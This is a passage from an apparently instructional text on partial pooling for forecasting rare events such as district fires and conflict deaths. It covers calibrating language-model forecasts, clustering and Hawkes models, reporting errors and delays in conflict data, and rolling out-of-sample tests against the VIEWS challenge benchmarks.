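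These findings do not count against pooling district records, because a district's own frequency has no consistent bias. The ensemble was consistently biased, and running it 5,000 times would still give a figure near 81%. With M fixed at 54, adding members would make the estimate worse, because the formula would put more weight on the biased share. It is therefore better to pool the observed days first and then use the ensemble's forecast as a signal in a regression than to add ensemble members to a district's record as if they were observed days.

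### Forecasts from AI models

A language model's probability is the same type of signal, since it is usually related to the outcome but may be biased. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, May 2026) presents the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which corrects such forecasts. A one-billion-parameter language model based on Llama 3.2 takes a question and another model's probability and outputs a mixture of five beta distributions. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast.

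Each question has only one outcome, so the outcomes cannot determine the spread of these distributions, just as one day of data per district cannot determine M. To set the spread, Dai and colleagues also train the calibrator on human forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket.

The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than standard corrections, and the spread of its distribution predicted forecasting errors better than the models' stated confidence did. But that spread reflects disagreement among Metaculus users or movements in the Polymarket price over time, not the number of days of local data. A forecaster should therefore use the mean as a signal and not add a district's fires to the calibrator's α and β.

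Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a correction that borrows information across sources of questions, such as prediction markets and economic databases. The formula is

ln(corrected odds) = a × ln(forecast odds) + b + δ_s,

where δ_s is an adjustment for source s. A penalty on large adjustments pulls them toward zero, which is partial pooling of the sources' biases. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with other experiments on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and covered 400 cases with forecast dates in October and November 2025.

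The correction gave no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the calibration tests. If anything, that test favored the correction, because the data used to fit it could include other forecasts for the same question. In preliminary tests, the correction improved the forecasts of Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, by 1.0 point on a 100-point version of the Brier score when the model was given the market price and by 1.8 points when it was not. Because δ_s moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, it can correct probabilities that are too high, but a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own value of a.

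Murphy also ran the model five times per question and tried pulling the average toward a base rate when the runs disagreed, but tuning on past questions set this shrinkage to zero. Base rates alone were still hard to beat for very rare events. For example, the past frequency of a tenfold increase in conflict events rounded to 0%, and forecasting 0% was nearly optimal on the Brier score. A fire service that uses the log score should replace the 0% with a small positive probability.

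These results apply to models available in the spring of 2026. A newer model's signal has its own bias, so a service that switches models should re-estimate a, b and any adjustments from forecasts the new model makes before the outcomes are known.

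## Dependent days, changing rates and errors in the record

The pooled estimates for districts A, B and C assume that each district's days are independent, that its daily probability never changes and that the record is correct. Real daily data often violate all three assumptions. Forecasts for the whole region are also inaccurate if a storm or an offensive raises the event probability in many districts at once.

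### Events that follow events

A fire can flare up again the next day, and one attack can provoke another. The simplest model of such clustering is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of an event depends only on whether there was one the day before. Let p be the long-run share of days with an event and r the correlation between one day and the next. The chance of an event is then

- p + (1−p)r after a day with an event, and
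- p(1−r) after a day without one.

*Overdispersion Phenomenon in Stochastic Modeling of Precipitation* (Katz and Parlange, 1998) fitted this model to 78 Januaries of rainfall in Chico, California. It estimated a 57% chance of rain after a wet day and 21% after a dry one. The correlation r is the difference between these probabilities, 0.36.

Clustered days carry less information about the long-run rate because they partly repeat each other. The correlation between two days that are k days apart is r^k, and adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the event count by about (1+r)/(1−r). A record of n days is therefore worth about

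n(1−r)/(1+r)

independent days, which is its effective sample size. A January in Chico is worth about 15 days instead of 31.

If r is 0.5 in the fire region, B's 30 days count as 10 and its three fires count as one. B's estimate falls from 5.0% to (1+1)/(50+10) = 3.3%, because all three fires may belong to a single outbreak. A's estimate rises from 1.25% to 1.7%, and C's falls from 8.9% to 7.3%.

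Just after a fire, however, the risk in B is far higher than 5%. With p at 3.3% and r at 0.5, the chance of a fire is 52% on the day after a fire and 1.7% on the day after a quiet day. The 3.3% is the average over all days, so it suits a forecast for a date several weeks away. A forecast for tomorrow should depend on whether B has a fire today.

The effective sample size also doesn't account for when B's fires happened. A forecaster who has the dates can separately pool the chance of a fire after a quiet day. Suppose this chance has a prior of Beta(0.5, 49.5), with a mean of 1%. If B's three fires came on consecutive days in the middle of the month, only one of them followed a quiet day, and the estimate is 2.0%. If they came ten days apart, all three followed quiet days, and the estimate is 4.6%.

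Clustering can also distort the fitted prior. The forecaster derived an M of 50 from the excess variance in the reference record, but identical districts with an r of about 0.23 would produce the same excess variance. Only the dates of the fires can distinguish clustering from differences between districts. If the districts were identical and r were 0.23, about 28 of the 120 fires would be followed by another the next day. If the days were independent and the districts differed as Beta(1, 49) implies, only four or five would be. When fires cluster, the forecaster should replace n in the moment formula with the effective number of days. Otherwise, the estimated variance between districts will include variance from clustering, and M will be too small.

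A Markov chain with a one-day memory can still understate clustering. In Chico, it missed about 25% of the variance in the number of wet days, so a January gave only about as much information as 11 independent days. The chance of rain fell from 21% after one dry day to 16% after four. A chain with a memory of three or four days eliminated this shortfall in variance, and so did a model that included large-scale air circulation. Some of the persistence may therefore come from weather patterns that last for weeks.

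### Self-exciting models

Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, let the influence of an event fade gradually instead of ending after one day. The expected number of events today is

baseline + a × [sum over past events of g(days since the event)].

Here a is the average number of further events that each event sets off, and g spreads their timing over the following days. If the baseline is 1% a day, a is 0.5, and g starts at 0.2 and falls by a fifth each day, the long-run rate is 1%/(1−0.5) = 2%. The day after an isolated fire, the rate is 1% + 0.5 × 0.2 = 11%. If no other fire follows, the rate falls to 2.3% by the tenth day and continues toward 1%.

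*Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events using discrete-time Hawkes processes* (Browning, Patten and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ACLED's weekly counts from 2010 to 2014 of six types of event, from protests to battles, in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The model pulls each region's baseline toward the average of its neighbours, which is a form of partial pooling. All regions of a country share the same a and g for each type of event.

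Both self-exciting models fitted better than a model with only a baseline. One of them also let events raise the rate in nearby regions, but neither was clearly better than the other. The strength of the self-exciting effect, a, varied widely and was close to zero in several cases, especially in Sri Lanka. The influence of past events faded quickly in Nepal and Sri Lanka but generally lasted longer in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

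This is good evidence of clustering but does not prove that one event causes the next. A long strike, a military campaign or the way journalists cover events could produce the same pattern. Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød, in *In the Spotlight*, studied protests against authoritarian governments from 2003 to 2012 and found that a protest received more news reports if it followed a widely covered one in the same country. The effect faded quickly with time and distance. They controlled for the size and violence of the protests, so the later protests probably did not get more reports because they were more newsworthy. A database built from news reports may therefore show a burst of protests partly because reporters were already there.

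### Seasons and calendar effects

An average of 2% a day can hide a large seasonal difference. Suppose the average district has a 6.5% daily chance of fire during a three-month summer and 0.5% during the rest of the year. Three fires in 30 summer days are close to the expected 1.95, but three in 30 spring days are far above the expected 0.15.

The forecaster can allow for this by comparing each district with the region on the same dates. If E is the number of fires an average district would have had on the observed days, the district's rate relative to the region is about

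(α + y)/(α + E).

With no seasons, E is 0.6 for B and the ratio is 4/1.6 = 2.5, which gives 5% as before. If B's record comes from summer, the ratio is 1.4 and the forecast for a summer day is 8.8%. If it comes from spring, the ratio is 3.5 and the forecast for a summer day is 23%. The 23% forecast assumes that B's danger exceeds the region's by the same factor all year. If farmers burning stubble caused the spring fires, this assumption could be badly wrong.

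Weekends, holidays and elections can enter E in the same way. One district has too few fires to detect these effects, but 200 districts together may have enough. Adding districts does not make up for a short record, however, because data from only one summer are not enough to tell whether that summer was typical.

### Giving old days less weight

Rates also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the calendar. A forecaster can respond by multiplying each past day by a weight that shrinks with its age, and adding the weighted fires and quiet days to α and β. With a half-life of 90 days, a day from three months ago counts half as much as yesterday. District C's 300 days then count as 117, and its estimate depends on when its 30 fires happened:

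| When C's fires happened | All days weighted equally | Half-life of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first 100 days | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Evenly spread | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| All in the last 100 days | 8.9% | 13.1% |

The middle row shows the cost. If C has not changed, discarding old information pulls its estimate too far toward the prior mean.

A simple calculation shows how to balance relevance against sample size. If the rate rises by d a day, the average over the last n days lags behind today's rate by about nd/2. The variance of that average over k districts is about p(1−p)/(kn). The sum of the squared lag and the variance is smallest when

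n³ = 2p(1−p)/(k d²).

If a 2% rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, the best window is about 207 days for a single district but only 35 days for the average of 200 independent districts. The forecaster can therefore update the prior mean from recent data and use a longer history for each district and for the prior strength.

Conflict forecasters face the same trade-off. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, warn that local and geopolitical changes can make historical patterns less useful. They tuned their models on a moving five-year window but then fitted them to all the available history. Keeping the old data makes sense because fewer than 0.4% of their monthly grid-cell observations contained any deaths. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, let the predictors differ between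 countries and forecast horizons. In 9 of 35 countries, the data varied too little to fit the model, so they used the historical average instead.

Sudden shifts cannot be predicted by weighting past days differently. Browning and colleagues used their model to forecast the first three months of 2015. Most counts fell within the 95% intervals, but counts of riots, protests and explosions in Bangladesh rose far above them during a political crisis. The previous year had been calm, so the self-exciting part of the model added little. Such a model can raise its forecasts after the first events of a crisis, but predicting those first events requires other information, such as a signal from the news.

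Some apparent shifts in event rates come from changes in data collection. ACLED expanded its capacity and changed its reporting methods in 2016, and Browning and colleagues chose their study period partly to avoid this change. A forecaster who fits a prior to data from both before and after such a change could mistake better reporting for more violence.

### Shocks that many districts share

The crisis in Bangladesh also shows that danger can rise in many places at once. In the fire region, 200 districts, each with a 2% chance of a fire per day, average 4 fires a day. If the districts are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 2, and more than ten fires occur on about one day a year.

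Now suppose that a hot, dry wind blows on 5% of days. On those days every district has a 21% chance of fire, and on all others 1%. Each district's overall probability is still 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%. But the expected number of fires across the region is 42 on a windy day and two on any other. The standard deviation of the daily total is 8.9, and more than ten fires occur on about 18 days a year.

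A forecast of 2% for every district would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so checking the districts one by one would not reveal the problem. The error appears only in the total, whose variance is

kμ(1−μ) × [1 + (k−1)c],

where k is the number of districts and c is the correlation between two districts on the same day. This is the overdispersion formula again, with districts in place of days. In the example c is only 0.1, but the formula multiplies it by 199. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of districts, would triple the variance.

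Shared shocks also make the reference record less informative. Thirty days contain an average of 1.5 windy days, and about one month in five has none. The standard error of the region's mean is therefore about 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.23, and recording more districts over the same month would barely reduce it. The best window for the drifting regional average grows from 35 days to about 96. Comparisons between districts suffer less because they all had the same windy days.

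The best remedy is a signal that predicts the shock. With a reliable wind forecast, the service can give each district a probability of 21% or 1%, depending on the wind, and treat the districts as independent given the wind. Without a forecast, it can simulate the total by first drawing whether the day is windy and then drawing the fires. The same method works for an offensive that affects many towns, although there may be too few past offensives to estimate how often they happen or how far they spread.

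### False entries and missing events

Suppose the record contains 70% of the true events and marks an event on 1% of quiet days. If the true rate is 2%, 10,000 district-days produce 140 correct entries and 98 false ones. The recorded rate is then 2.38%, and 41% of the entries are false. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formulas, which medical researchers use for imperfect tests.

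The average recorded rate is almost right because the two errors nearly cancel, but the rates for individual districts can be well off. A district with a true rate of 0.1% has a recorded rate of 1.1%, while one with a true rate of 10% has a recorded rate of 7.9%. The recorded rates therefore vary less between districts than the true rates do, and a prior fitted to a large record of this kind would have a strength of about 126 days instead of 50.

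If s is the share of events in the record and f is the share of quiet days with a false entry, the recorded rate is s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate − f)/(s − f).

Here (2.38% − 1%)/(70% − 1%) = 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this correction and notes that it fails when s equals f, because the record then contains no information about the events.

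Applying the formula to a short record is a mistake. It would change A's recorded rate from 0% to −1.4%. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which uses the correction for faults in industrial machines, sets negative results to zero. That would put A back at 0%. B's rate would rise from 10% to 13%, because dividing by 0.69 also enlarges the chance error.

It is better to pool the recorded events first and then correct the pooled estimates. With the recorded mean of 2.38% and an M of 126, this gives 1.3% for A, 4.1% for B and 9.8% for C. Including the error rates in the model gives nearly the same results for A and B, 1.4% and 4.3%. B's estimate is lower than the original 5.0% because some of its three recorded fires may be false.

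For rare events, the corrected rate depends heavily on f, the false-entry rate. If f were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same recorded 2.38% would imply a true rate of 2.7%, and if f were 2%, it would imply only 0.6%. Changing s from 60% to 80% has a much smaller effect, lowering the corrected rate from 2.3% to 1.7%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction needs unbiased estimates of the error rates, which usually require a sample of independently checked days.

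That sample must resemble the rest of the record. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, the reviewer wrongly flagged 58% of normal cases in a test of especially hard cases. For groups of easier cases, the paper assumes a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% and corrects each group separately. Error rates must also stay constant over time, as *From case counts to probability sampling* notes for disease surveillance.

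### What conflict databases miss

The assumption of constant error rates is especially doubtful for conflict data, which rely largely on news reports. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compared international news with a military record of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. An attack was more likely to appear in the news if the area had mobile-phone coverage. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news data, but not in the military data.

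It is less clear whether the same bias explains results from Africa. Weidmann expected reporting bias to matter less for severe attacks, and found that the apparent effect of phones on violence shrank as severity rose. But *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply by Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who found that the effect was stable across levels of severity. The effect also held in simulations where up to 25% of events in areas without coverage were missing. The dispute is about whether phones increase violence. Even if they do, unequal reporting is still a problem for forecasters because it distorts the differences between districts.

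Other comparisons suggest that the problem is widespread. *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver, 2022) compares news-based databases with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The gaps between the two kinds of record depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapons, the target and the perpetrator. *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that news reports also miss more events in remote areas and before elections. Shaver and colleagues monitored the Associated Press's coverage plans for one month and found 65 relevant events, mostly protests. For 25 of these, the agency planned photos or video but no written article, so a database built from articles alone could miss them.

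Pooling does not correct for events that the news misses. If two districts both have a true rate of 5% a day, but the news covers 70% of events in one and 35% in the other, their estimates approach 3.5% and 1.75% as the records grow longer, and the forecaster becomes more confident that the second district is safer. It is also hard to infer reporting rates from population. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network (2026)* found a correlation of 0.59 between countries' populations and their ACLED event counts, but more populous countries could have more violence, better reporting or both.

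A second source can help estimate how many events are missing. Cook, Blas and colleagues (2016), in *Two Wrongs Make a Right*, compare this to marking fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose one news agency reports 60 events, another reports 50, and 30 appear in both. The first agency has reported 60% of the second's events. If the agencies work independently, it has also reported about 60% of all events, which puts the total at about 100. Together the agencies report 80 different events, so about 20 are missing from both.

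Cook and colleagues simulated two sources that missed about 35% and 20% of events, with errors that depended on the predictor. A standard model that ignored the missing events gave 95% intervals that never contained the predictor's true effect. Their method for estimating missing events assumes that no reports are false and that, apart from known influences, the sources miss events independently. News agencies often follow each other's stories, which increases the overlap between their reports and makes the estimate of missing events too low.

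A forecaster who only wants to predict which events the database will record does not need to correct for missing events, as long as reporting stays the same. Recorded events are a reasonable target for comparing models, but a poor one for deciding where civilians need protection.

### Quiet days and unobserved days

An empty entry can mean that nothing happened, that nobody was watching, or that a report has not arrived yet. Reporting delays are large in conflict data. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week from June 2024 to June 2025. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the database contained 445 events at the end of that month and 870 by December. Delays also varied by country, with many events in Cameroon appearing late and more of Sudan's appearing early.

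These delays matter most when the forecaster gives recent days more weight, because the newest days are the least complete. For rare events with few false entries, a simple remedy is to count each day as a fraction of a day, equal to the share of its events that the forecaster expects to be in the record already. If that share is 51%, as in the June example, 30 recent days count as about 15. A's estimate then rises from 1.25% to 1.5%, and B's from 5.0% to 6.1%. The shares should come from past downloads for the same country and type of event.

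Unobserved days are left out of a district's day count. If cloud blocked the satellite's view of district B on 10 of its 30 days, the record is three fires in 20 days and the estimate is 4/70 = 5.7%. Counting the cloudy days as days without fire would give 5.0%. To make this correction, the forecaster needs a log of when each district was observed.

Leaving out unobserved days is safe only if events are as likely on them as on observed days. Cloud may come with rain, which makes fires less likely. In conflicts, events are often more likely on unobserved days, because governments may shut down the internet during unrest. Shaver and colleagues say this probably happened after the 2022 protests in Iran. If nothing is known about B's 10 missing days, its estimate could be anywhere from 4/80 = 5.0%, if none had an event, to 14/80 = 17.5%, if all did. A forecaster can narrow this range by checking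 a few of the missing days against another source, such as hospital records or local interviews.

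## Testing pooled forecasts on later days

Clustering, drift and missing reports can all make pooled forecasts less accurate than the fitted model implies. To measure their accuracy, the forecaster has to score them on days that were not used to fit the model.

### Splitting the record by date

A sound test imitates the way the service will use the forecasts:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Fit the prior and update each district's estimate using only earlier days.
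2. Forecast the days after the cut-off, using only what the service would have known at the time.
3. Score these forecasts and those of simpler rivals on the same districts and days.
4. Move the cut-off forward, for example by a month, and repeat.

Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, recommends this rolling test for airline demand and warns against shuffling the days. A random split lets information from the future into the fit. Suppose a forecaster puts half of all district-days in the test at random. On a day of hot, dry wind, about 21 of the 100 districts in the fitting half have a fire. A model with a term for each date can use those fires to predict fires in the other 100 districts, but a real forecaster would not have known about them that morning. A random split also hides drift, because the fitting days surround the test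 days.

If reports arrive late, the test should include the same delay. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict forecasting challenge in which the VIEWS project supplied data up to April 2024 for forecasts that began in July. The project left the same gap before each earlier test year. A fire service should also use the record as it stood on the cut-off date, without later reports.

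The forecaster must choose the strata, the half-life for old data and any warning threshold before looking at the test days. The preprint *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) reports that one entrant chose how many past months to use for each country by minimizing the error on the test set. If that test set covers the years on which the entry was later scored, its scores for those years are too favourable.

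Testing on later days in the same 200 districts measures only how well the method works in districts that already have a record. If the service must forecast for new districts, the forecaster should also hold out whole districts, for example 40 at a time, fit the prior to the other 160, and forecast later days in the 40 as if they had no history. If the new districts will be in a new region, the forecaster should hold out whole regions, because neighbouring districts resemble each other.

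### Rivals to beat

Pooling has to beat the two methods it replaces, which are forecasting from each district's own frequency and forecasting from one frequency shared by all districts. It should also beat a fixed weak prior, which requires no fitting, and a regression on known features, which requires no local history. The table shows the expected penalty per day for forecasts based on 30-day records, if the districts' probabilities follow Beta(1, 49).

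| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Own frequency | 0.01986 | infinite |
| 2% everywhere | 0.01960 | 0.0980 |
| Fixed prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.02068 | 0.1074 |
| Fixed prior, Beta(0.5, 24.5) | 0.01949 | 0.0956 |
| Pooled, Beta(1, 49) | 0.01946 | 0.0951 |
| True probabilities | 0.01922 | 0.0896 |

Even someone who knew every district's true probability would have a Brier score only 2% better than the constant forecast's, because most of that score comes from chance. Pooling achieves a little over a third of that improvement.

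Of the two fixed priors, Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 50%, does worse than forecasting 2% everywhere. Beta(0.5, 24.5) does almost as well as the fitted prior. It has a mean of 2% and as much weight as 25 days of data, which is half the correct strength. Fitting M precisely therefore adds little if a forecaster already has a good idea of the base rate.

A regression can also score nearly as well as pooling. In the earlier example, where wooded districts average 3% and farmland averages 1%, a forecast based only on land type has an expected Brier score of 0.01950. Pooling within the two land types would lower it to about 0.01941, so a good regression is often best used as the prior mean.

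### How the scores treat a forecast of zero

If the true daily probability of a fire in district A is 1.25%, forecasting 0% instead raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00016 a day, but the log score becomes infinite at the first fire. After 30 days, about 124 of the 200 districts would have an observed frequency of zero. Those districts would have about 47 fires over the next 30 days, so using observed frequencies as forecasts would almost certainly give an infinite log score.

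Software often avoids this by replacing 0% with a tiny positive floor, but the result then depends on the floor chosen. The expected log score of the districts' own frequencies is 0.110 with a floor of 0.1%, 0.163 with one in a million, and 0.270 with one in a trillion. A tester should therefore set the floor before seeing the results, and report it. The Brier score needs no floor, but it barely penalizes a service for telling 124 districts that a fire is impossible. Reporting both scores shows this difference.

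### Detecting a small difference

A test on 200 districts over 30 days contains only about 120 fires. The Brier score of the constant 2% forecast would vary by about 0.0022 between such tests by chance alone, which is 15 times the 0.00014 improvement expected from pooling. Scoring one method in June and the other in July would therefore be almost useless for deciding which is better.

Comparing the forecasts in pairs removes most of this noise. For each district and day, the forecaster subtracts one method's penalty from the other's, then averages the differences. A month with many fires raises both penalties by similar amounts, which largely cancel. In the example, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.00008. The expected gain is 1.8 standard errors, so the test would fail to show a statistically clear advantage more than half the time. With 500 districts, it would show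 one about 80% of the time. The gap between the fitted prior and the better fixed prior is only about 0.00003, so detecting it would take a far larger test.

These calculations assume that the districts' fires are independent. If a hot wind raises the danger everywhere on 5% of days, as in the earlier example, the variance of the daily total is about 20 times what it would be under independence. For comparing a forecast of 2% everywhere with one of 3% everywhere, 6,000 district-days then provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones. The problem is smaller when one method forecasts higher than the other in some districts and lower in others, because part of the wind's shared effect cancels out.

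To allow for shared and lasting shocks, the forecaster can compute the uncertainty from blocks of days:

1. Divide the test period into blocks, such as weeks, that are longer than most bursts of fires.
2. Average the paired differences over all districts and days in each block.
3. Draw as many blocks as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and average them.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate interval for the true difference.

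A month has only about four weekly blocks, too few for a reliable interval. A year has 52, but they still cover only one summer. To generalize to other districts as well as other days, the service should also resample whole districts.

### Calibration by stratum

A forecast can get the total right even if it is wrong for almost every district. The table therefore groups the 200 districts by their number of fires in the first 30 days and shows how many fires each method predicts for each group in the next 30 days.

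| Fires in first 30 days | Districts | Own frequency | 2% everywhere | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 0 | 74 | 47 |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 29 | 36 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 36 | 6 | 17 |
| All districts | 200 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

All three methods predict 120 fires in total, so comparing totals would not distinguish them. If the prior is right, the actual numbers will be close to the last column. If the districts with three or more past fires later have 30 fires instead of 17, the forecaster is probably shrinking too much. If they have only eight, M is probably too small, or the earlier fires came in bursts.

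Grouping locations by past fires is the most direct way to check the amount of shrinkage, but it is also useful to compare forecasts with outcomes by land type, season, signal level and record length. For example, a forecast of 2% everywhere predicts 60 fires in the wooded half of the region, where about 90 would happen, and 60 on the farmland, where about 30 would. Hegre and colleagues likewise expected a VIEWS benchmark to be well calibrated globally but very poor for single countries, because it gives every country nearly the same forecast, drawn from the past 20 years worldwide.

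Small strata take longer to test. If the forecasts predict five fires in a stratum, any count from one to ten is compatible with chance, even before allowing for differences between districts. With 20 strata, about one will fall outside its 95% range even if every forecast is right.

The strata must also depend only on what the forecaster knew beforehand. For example, scoring only the days that had a fire would give a perfect score to a forecast of 100% everywhere.

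### A simulation of airline demand

Gudavadze compared most of these competing methods in a simulation of requests for airline seats. The simulation used the Poisson-gamma model, which is the counterpart of the beta-binomial for counts. Each of 400 routes had its own request rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. Most routes had one departure a day, and the others had two or three. Gudavadze fitted the methods to 14 days of data, tested them on the next 28 days, and repeated this 30 times for each average rate.

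The table shows results for average rates of 0.15 and 0.30 requests per departure. The log score measures how well the forecast predicted the exact number of requests, and the Brier score measures only how well it predicted whether there were any.

| Forecast | Log score, rate 0.15 | Log score, rate 0.30 | Brier score, rate 0.15 | Brier score, rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rate | 0.585 | 0.909 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
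| Separate rates | 0.731 | 0.899 | 0.133 | 0.170 |
| Fixed weak prior | 0.530 | 0.774 | 0.132 | 0.169 |
| Pooled rates | 0.525 | 0.770 | 0.131 | 0.169 |

At the lower rate, separate rates have by far the worst log score but almost tie with pooling on the Brier score. About a quarter of routes would have no requests in 14 days at that rate, so their separate estimates would be zero. Gudavadze replaced these zeros with a "negligible positive value", so the log score of 0.731 depends on that value and is a poor measure of pooling's advantage.

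The fixed prior is the more informative comparison. Its mean was one request per departure, more than six times the true average, but it carried only as much weight as half a departure, so the data quickly outweighed it. It achieved about 98% of the improvement from 0.731 to 0.525, so most of that improvement came from avoiding zeros and only a little from learning how much the routes differ. A fitted prior should help more in fire forecasting, because fires are rarer and a badly centred prior does more damage, as Beta(1, 1) did above.

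Two other measures in the study work poorly for rare events. Separate rates had the lowest mean absolute error at a rate of 0.15 (0.304, compared with 0.316 for pooling), but forecasts that are too low can score better on absolute error than correct ones. If the true probability of a fire is 2%, a forecast of 0% has an expected absolute error of 0.02, while the correct forecast of 2% has an expected absolute error of 0.039. The 90% intervals for pooled rates contained about 98% of the outcomes. Gudavadze attributes the excess mostly to the small number of likely counts, since an interval of whole numbers can rarely contain exactly 90% of the probability.

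Gudavadze then added variation that the Poisson model leaves out, such as that from group bookings, and fitted the methods to 28 days of data. With the strongest added variation, the log score was 0.552 for pooling, 0.554 for the fixed prior, 0.624 for one shared rate and 0.627 for separate rates. Estimating the leftover variation and widening the forecast to match lowered pooling's score to 0.529, but made almost no difference when the added variation was mild. A yes-or-no forecast for a single day has no separate spread to widen, because its probability determines its variance. For fires, widening therefore applies to forecasts of totals over many days or districts.

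The main simulation was almost certain to favor pooling because Gudavadze drew the rates from the same family of distributions that the method assumes. The routes were also independent, and their underlying rates never changed. Such a simulation can expose mistakes in the code, show how large a gain to expect if the model is right, and help plan a test, as in the calculation for 200 and 500 districts. It cannot show that real routes or districts behave like the model. Data simulated from a different process, such as a region with both quiet and active districts or one where districts share windy days, would test pooling harder, but only data from real later days can show whether pooling improves forecasts in practice.

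### Simple benchmarks in the VIEWS challenge

Conflict forecasters ran such a test on real data in the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge. Thirteen teams forecast monthly deaths in state-based conflicts, for countries worldwide or for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Their forecasts covered the past years 2018 to 2023 and the months from July 2024 to June 2025, whose outcomes were not yet known. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the organizers stored the forecasts for the unknown months until the outcomes arrived, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

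The challenge's benchmarks closely resemble no pooling and complete pooling, but it does not test the beta-binomial directly, because its data are monthly and its target is a number of deaths. The table shows the benchmarks' average scores for 2018 to 2023, taken from Hegre and colleagues. The score adds up the Brier penalties for "no deaths", "at most one death", "at most two" and so on, so a few very violent months can dominate it.

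| Benchmark | Countries | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 0.45 |
| Place's latest available month | 158.2 | 2.15 |
| Place's own past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Past 12 months of the cell and its neighbours | not used | 0.45 |

For countries, forecasts based on each country's past 12 months did best, while the benchmark that treats all countries alike scored 56.2, barely better than forecasting no deaths. For grid cells, where about 99% of months have no deaths, forecasts based on a cell's own past 12 months did worse than forecasting no deaths. More detailed figures from Mittermaier and colleagues show that adding the neighbours' months, a crude form of local pooling, improved the score in all six years and beat the forecast of no deaths in four. Pooling theory predicts this pattern, because a place's own history is less informative when events are rarer.

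The yearly scores also show why one test year is not enough. The latest-month benchmark scored 9.5 for countries in 2019 but 679 in 2023, when a forecast of no deaths scored 54. For this reason, Hegre and colleagues planned to weight the past years and the unknown months about equally.

The organizers also had to avoid infinite log scores, so they sorted the possible numbers of deaths into 11 ranges and added one artificial draw to each. An all-zero forecast made of 1,000 draws then gives violence a probability of 10/1,011, or about 1%. This works like a weak prior, and it has less effect when a forecast has more draws. The 12-month benchmark for grid cells scored 0.08 in 2018 in the organizers' calculation but 0.86 in Mittermaier and colleagues', probably because 11 artificial draws nearly double a sample of 12. Their comparison on the main score avoids this problem.

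On that main score, their global model, a combination of decision-tree methods, beat every benchmark in all six years, but by small margins. In 2022 it scored 1.127, compared with 1.131 for the neighbours benchmark. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated forecasts to argue that such gaps reflect real improvements. The simulation shows that a small gap can correspond to a meaningful difference in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out chance. A paired comparison by blocks would be better evidence against chance, though winning in all six years is already fairly strong evidence.

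Their results by country depend heavily on which cases are included. Across all countries, the model's average rank was fifth among six methods, because about half the countries had no violence, and there any forecast above zero scored worse than the all-zero benchmark. Among countries that did have violence in a given year, the model ranked first. But selecting countries by the outcome favours higher forecasts, so grouping them by their past violence would be fairer.

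PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that its Conflictology benchmark, which is based on recent conflict history, led the live part at both the country and grid levels as of February 2025. The country standings are provisional because they cover only part of the year. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models had finished first among the contributions at the grid level. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on the previous year's work, directs readers to an online leaderboard for the monthly and overall results.
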